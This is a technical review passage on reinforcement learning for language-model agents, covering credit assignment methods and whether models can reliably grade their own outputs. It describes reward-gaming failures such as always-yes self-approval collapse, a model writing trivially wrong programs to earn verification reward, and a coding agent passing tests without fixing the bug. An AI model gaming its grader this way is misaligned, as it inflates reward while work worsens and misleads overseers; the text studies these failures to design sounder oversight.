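A judge's opinion is less risky if it decides only which step to examine. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) use a judge this way in PROVER, the method introduced in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A separate language model compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task and picks out a segment of at most four turns that may explain the difference.

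PROVER then restores the environment to its state just before the segment, lets the current policy finish the task eight times, and does the same from just after the segment. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage. For example, if two of eight attempts in a group succeed, each success has a GRPO advantage of 0.75. If the policy then succeeds in two of eight continuations from before a segment of a successful attempt and six of eight from after it, the segment's tokens get an extra 0.5, for a total of 1.25.

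This is VinePPO's measurement applied to one promising segment instead of every step. The table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and a question-answering task with a search tool:

| Method | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Judge labels every action directly (CriticSearch) | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

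CriticSearch and PROVER used the same language model as judge, so the comparison between them is evidence that measuring a segment's effect works better than trusting the judge's labels. The judge was still useful for finding segments. On the question-answering task, the measured advantage was positive for 62.5% of the segments it picked, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen ones.

With the larger model, PROVER generated only 2% to 17% more text than GRPO. But it needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. Each training step also took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on question answering. These scores come from repeated tests that measure variation between evaluations, not between training runs.

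The method also introduces a bias by keeping positive estimates and discarding negative ones. Suppose a segment has no effect, and the policy succeeds half the time whether it continues from before or after the segment. With eight continuations from each point, the estimate is positive 40% of the time by chance, and the average bonus is about 0.1 instead of zero. The bias is smaller when success or failure is nearly certain. Keeping the negative estimates would remove the bias for any given segment.

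A critic can also be used to choose where to collect more samples. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic for agents and samples extra continuations from the points where another sample is expected to reduce the critic's error most. It counts the critic's prediction as one observation and averages it with the results of the continuations. If the critic predicts 0.2 and two of three continuations succeed, the refined value is (0.2 + 2)/4 = 0.55. The critic then trains on the new results, which can inform its later predictions in similar situations.

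FOCUS sets λ to 0, so each stretch of work gets credit only for the change in refined value. With a 9-billion-parameter model and the same generation budget per step, it scored 55.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, compared with 48.2% for GRPO and 46.6% for VinePPO. On legal reasoning it scored 56.5%, compared with 52.4% for GRPO and 49.4% for VinePPO. With a 27-billion-parameter model, its lead over GRPO on legal reasoning was 2 points, within the margin of error. These results suggest that bootstrapping from a learned critic can work on long tasks if fresh outcomes keep correcting its predictions.

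## Can a model be trusted to grade itself?

The harm a mistaken verdict can cause depends on how the verdict is used. RL^V uses an answer key to label every training example, and its verifier only chooses among finished answers. If the verifier picks a wrong answer, the user receives it, but the mistake doesn't affect training.

A verifier's mistakes matter more when the solver reads each verdict and revises its work, as in the loop that Wu and Raghunathan built. Their loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution, so each extra round is another chance to accept a wrong one. Suppose a problem is beyond the solver, and the verifier wrongly accepts 20% of its attempts. If those errors are independent, the verifier has about a 99% chance of accepting a wrong solution within 20 rounds. When Wu and Raghunathan used an untrained verifier, its scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed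 flat. On one set of hard science questions, accuracy was 11.5% without verification and 11.4% with it. On mathematics, the solutions that their trained verifier accepted were correct three to five times as often, at the same acceptance rate.

Self-grading is most dangerous when the model's grade is also its reward. Approving a wrong answer then reinforces that answer, and the model can raise its reward just by approving more answers.

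### Approving everything

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues at Cohere, 2026) tested this use of verdicts on instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist. Command R7B, a small Cohere model, wrote responses and judged its own work on each item. GRPO trained the model with full reward for passing every item and partial credit for passing some.

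IFEval is a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check. Command R7B's score on it fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 steps of training on its own verdicts without safeguards. Dash and colleagues call this failure always-yes collapse. The verifier comes to approve nearly everything, so the reward goes up while the responses get worse.

The first of the two causes they give is that the solver and the verifier start with the same biases. The model tends to judge the responses it is likely to generate as correct, so the verifier is likely to be overconfident about the responses it has to grade. Testing the verifier on other models' responses could miss this overconfidence.

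The second cause shows up in the gradient. Let $s_\theta(x,y)$ be the score that the model gives its own response $y$ to prompt $x$. The expected reward now depends on the weights $\theta$ in two places, so its gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s_\theta(x,y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{write responses that score higher}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(x,y)\big]}_{\text{give the same responses higher scores}}.$$

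The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is zero when the grader is a separate program or model, because changing $\theta$ doesn't change the grader's scores.

Suppose one weight raises the log-odds of "Yes" for every response, and the verifier currently scores right answers 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. The second term always pushes that weight up. If the log-odds rise by 3, the scores become 0.99 and 0.95. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.97, although the answers are no better. The difference between the scores for right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.04.

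GRPO implementations normally treat the reward as a fixed number, which leaves out the second term. But training can still change the verifier, because it shares weights with the solver. If an update moves the shared weights by a small step $\Delta\theta$, the score of a response changes by about $\Delta\theta \cdot \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x,y)$, and the solving objective doesn't keep this change at zero.

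GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical scores, so the 19-point drop probably happened while the verdicts still varied but had become a poor measure of quality.

### Keeping the verifier strict

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards, one of which is to have the model judge each checklist item several times, making the reward less noisy. An item passes if at least 75% of the verdicts are "Yes".

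The model also trains as a verifier, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, which it labels using its own votes. A response becomes a positive example if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes" and a negative one if at most 37.5% are. With eight votes, that means at least six or at most three. Training ignores the responses in between.

The third safeguard penalizes "Yes" verdicts on responses that failed at least one item. The full objective is

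$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{solve}} + w\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{verify}} - u\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{yes}},$$

where $w$ is the verification weight, $\mathcal{J}_{\text{yes}}$ is the rate of those "Yes" verdicts, and $u$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Dash and colleagues justify the penalty with a calculation. Suppose the policy has reached the best trade-off between a high score and staying close to a reference model. Its probability for a response is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If we want this policy to favor responses known to be good, we should change the verifier's weights in the direction

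$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\nabla s\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla s\big]\Big).$$

The first average is over the good responses and the second is over what the policy writes. Raising every score equally achieves nothing because the increases in the two averages cancel. Plain self-reward lacks the second, negative term, and the penalty restores a rough version of it.

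The penalty is a blunt tool. If a response has three bullet points but uses the word "travel", the penalty also discourages the correct "Yes" for the bullet points. That may be why a strong penalty worked less well than a weak one:

| Who judges the training responses | Training steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A frozen copy of the initial model | 200 | 73.8% |
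| The model itself, known labels, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weak penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| The model itself, known labels and its own, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same with 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a separate model | 200 | 84.0% |
| A program that checks the true requirements | 200 | 87.2% |

With all the safeguards, self-reward gained 3.1 points, which is about 17 of the 541 prompts. The safeguarded runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would have kept working for the 400 steps over which the unprotected model got worse. The runs with separate judges were twice as long as the safeguarded runs, so that comparison is also uneven.

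The frozen copy is informative because it can't become more lenient. Training on its verdicts neither helped nor did harm, apparently because the initial model's judgment contained too little information to improve its own responses. The later gain may therefore come mostly from the known labels. Some of it could also come from practice at verifying, which improved solving in several earlier projects, rather than from the self-reward. A run with verifier training but no self-reward would help settle this.

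### Gaming the grader without fooling it

True labels don't prevent every kind of collapse. In V1, one model writes programs and rates them in pairs, and tests determine whether each program works and whether each rating was accurate. Singh and colleagues still had to guard against two ways the model could earn reward without improving.

One failure V1 describes is "Safe Bet Collapse", in which the verifier rates every program 0.5. V1 prevents this by giving no reward for a rating more than 0.2 from the truth, so the verifier gains nothing by hedging.

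Suppose a program has a 60% chance of being correct. If the reward were 1 minus the error, a rating of 0.5 would earn 0.5 and a rating of 1 would earn 0.6 on average, so hedging would lower the average reward by only 0.1. With the cut-off, a rating of 0.5 earns nothing, so hedging lowers the average reward by 0.6. The drawback is that a verifier that estimates a 60% chance does best with a rating of 1, so V1's ratings can't be read as probabilities. Under the squared-error reward in GenAC and the log-probability objective in RL^V, a model does best by reporting the probability it estimates.

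The other failure is the "Empty Solution Loop". If verification training includes pairs of wrong programs, the model can earn reward by writing empty or trivially wrong programs and correctly rejecting them. On a problem it has no chance of solving, it gives up no reward by doing this. The loop is possible because the same model writes the programs and so controls how hard they are to verify. Checking the verdicts against true labels would not reveal the loop, because the verdicts are accurate. To avoid it, V1 trains the verifier only on pairs that contain at least one correct program.

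### Frozen and shared judges

The best-controlled test of whether freezing the verifier is enough comes from image generation, not language modeling. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) studied models that both produce and interpret images. The reward was how strongly the model favored "Yes" when asked whether its image matched the prompt. In one version the verifier used the weights being trained, and in the other it used a frozen copy. Everything else was the same, and each version ran with five random seeds.

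Both versions got worse while their rewards rose. On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, scores fell by 9.4 points with shared weights and by 7.6 with the frozen judge, so most of the drop didn't depend on sharing weights. The generator learned to make coherent images that the judge scored highly but that got actions, relations or objects wrong.

Sharing also made the judge less accurate. Before training, Chen and Pan set aside pairs of good and bad images, then had the judge score them at each checkpoint. The shared judge ranked the good image higher 81% of the time at first, but only 63% by the end (chance is 50%). Their program had removed the direct reward gradient through the judge, so this decline was a side effect of updating the generator.

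The frozen judge still scored 81% on the old pairs, but its correlation with a panel of separate scoring models on new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly, and less each time. The highest correlation it reached in each round fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

Chen and Pan's fix freezes the judge after 250 steps and sends about one image in sixteen to the outside panel. On two benchmarks and two kinds of generator, this worked better than having the panel score every image. This result suggests that a self-judge can do much of the routine scoring if outside scores regularly correct it.

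Language models may behave differently. In the Soft-SVeRL experiments, a frozen self-judge left the solver about as good as it was at the start. But a frozen judge's repeated mistakes could matter in text too, as a toy experiment shows. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a network with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, a faulty verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer. The experiment kept the verifier's error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

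When every problem had its own wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and final accuracy was 97%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the wrong share ended at 16% on average, with large differences between runs, and accuracy was 84%. Because the problems share the model's weights, accepting an answer on one problem makes it more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely. Two corrections to the verifier that removed equally many errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. A model that grades itself probably makes many errors that repeat across problems, because the same misconception can affect both its answers and its verdicts on many of them.

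### Does checking add information?

Self-verification can help only if a model judges answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this difference the generation-verification gap. They measure it as the accuracy of the answers that remain after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus the accuracy of all the answers. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, suppose the solver is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones. The gap is then

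$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

Filtering a solver's answers with a verifier raises accuracy only when the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The verifier's overall accuracy is a poor measure of this gain. Suppose the solver is right 60% of the time. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones is correct 65% of the time, as is one that accepts 55% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The first raises accuracy by 4 points and the second by 20. However, the second also rejects more right answers, so the solver has to write more answers before one is accepted.

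On mathematics, Song and colleagues found little or no gap in the smallest models. With written reasoning before each score, the gap grew with the compute used in pretraining, once they measured it relative to the room for improvement. They also tested trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles:

| Qwen2 model | Trivia accuracy | Gain from self-checking | Sudoku accuracy | Gain from self-checking |
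|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but only the largest model benefited from grading its own answers. Checking a trivia answer seems to require the same knowledge as producing it. When models trained repeatedly on the answers they had approved, the gap between checking and answering on grade-school mathematics fell almost to zero within two or three rounds.

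These were base models from 2024 and earlier, and more recent evidence is less encouraging for self-verification. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of models from other families. Larger models judged answers more accurately overall, but models that were better at solving the tasks did not gain more from checking themselves. Verification helped more on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions that depend on knowledge.

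Training to reason raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35 points on average, but the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving, so the model has already missed the errors that remain. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3's reasoning training used GRPO, so a self-verifier added after such training may also help less, although Lu and colleagues tested models that had no special training as verifiers.

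For facts, the gap between recognizing a correct answer and producing it may depend on how often the model has seen the fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the answer, and the gap usually closed with more training. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on stock prices and basketball scores, with a gap for facts that had moderate coverage.

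This qualifies the trivia result but doesn't overturn it. Davidson and colleagues mainly asked models to accept correct statements and reject altered ones. Rejecting its own mistake can be harder for a model, because whatever led it to give the answer can also lead it to approve the answer. Davidson and colleagues also found that after a fact changed, models gave the new answer but often still approved the old one.

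### Do models favor their own errors?

Comparing families doesn't settle this question, because a strong model that checks other families' work is often checking weaker solvers, whose errors are easier to find and whose accuracy has more room to improve. However, Lu and colleagues found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, which suggests that solver strength isn't the only factor.

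*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) controls for more of these differences, though in another domain. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. The statistical analysis allowed for verifiers that were lenient in general and for models whose errors were convincing to all the verifiers.

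All six models were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for comparable errors from another model, so a verifier that accepted 50% of the other model's errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers.

This may not be a preference for familiar writing. Jin and colleagues also asked each model to answer again without seeing its first answer, and 79% of the time it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer. In a fresh conversation, the model has no earlier answer to agree with, but it still misreads the image in the same way.

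False approvals also persisted after feedback. After five rounds of self-correction, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved, and only 1.5% to 5.9% had become right. The team's method uses a more specific check. The model finds a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then examines that detail without seeing either answer. This cut false approvals by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that judged without seeing the proposed answer.

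### What true labels can fix

Supporters of joint training can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that most of these studies tested verifiers that had no special training or that trained on their own judgments. RL^V's verifier learns from true labels in every batch, so approving every solution increases its loss. If half the solutions are right, a verifier that gives every solution a 0.99 probability of "Yes" has an average loss of 2.31, compared with 0.69 for one that always gives 0.5.

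A jointly trained verifier also trains on the solver's latest mistakes, so it is less likely to become outdated as Chen and Pan's frozen judge did. Training on fresh solutions helped in both RISE and V1, but the image experiments show that the source of the labels matters too. In those experiments, a judge retrained on current images with its own labels still agreed less and less with the outside panel. Soft-SVeRL benefited from labels based on the model's own votes, but it used them alongside known labels.

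This protection depends on having true labels. When an answer key supplies them, the reward doesn't need the model's verdict. The verdict would be more useful for an essay or an open research question, but there is no answer key to correct it with. A modest set of expert labels may fill part of this gap, as in the first stage of DeepSeekMath-V2, but it is uncertain how well those labels protect the verifier on new kinds of work.

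Even a correct label is weak evidence of sound reasoning if it covers only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel counts as correct, and a verifier trained on this label learns to approve it. Verification training can also make the model worse at solving problems, since RL^V's single-sample accuracy falls at high verification weights.

### What counts as an independent check

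For oversight, a model's confidence in its own answer is useful for ranking answers, as the RL^V experiments showed, but a high score is not an independent check.

Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong. If a second check misses one error in five, 4% of all answers are wrong but approved. If the model checks itself and misses 71% of its errors, as in the medical study, that share is 14%.

A useful check needs a different source of information, such as a test that runs the code, a human expert, or a model that makes different mistakes. Separate weights aren't enough if both models learned from the same faulty data. Overseers can compare verifiers by collecting wrong answers from the current policy and counting how many each verifier accepts.

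They also need tests on a fixed set of labeled answers, which show whether the verifier has changed, and tests on newly labeled answers, which show whether it still works on the policy's current answers. Chen and Pan's frozen judge passed the first kind perfectly but failed the second.

A scalar critic trained on the same rewards isn't an independent check either. Suppose a coding agent finds a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug, and this trick works 95% of the time. An accurate critic would predict a value of 0.95 for the trick, because it is trained to predict the reward, not whether the reward was deserved. Separate weights prevent policy updates from overwriting the critic, but it still learns every mistake in its training rewards.
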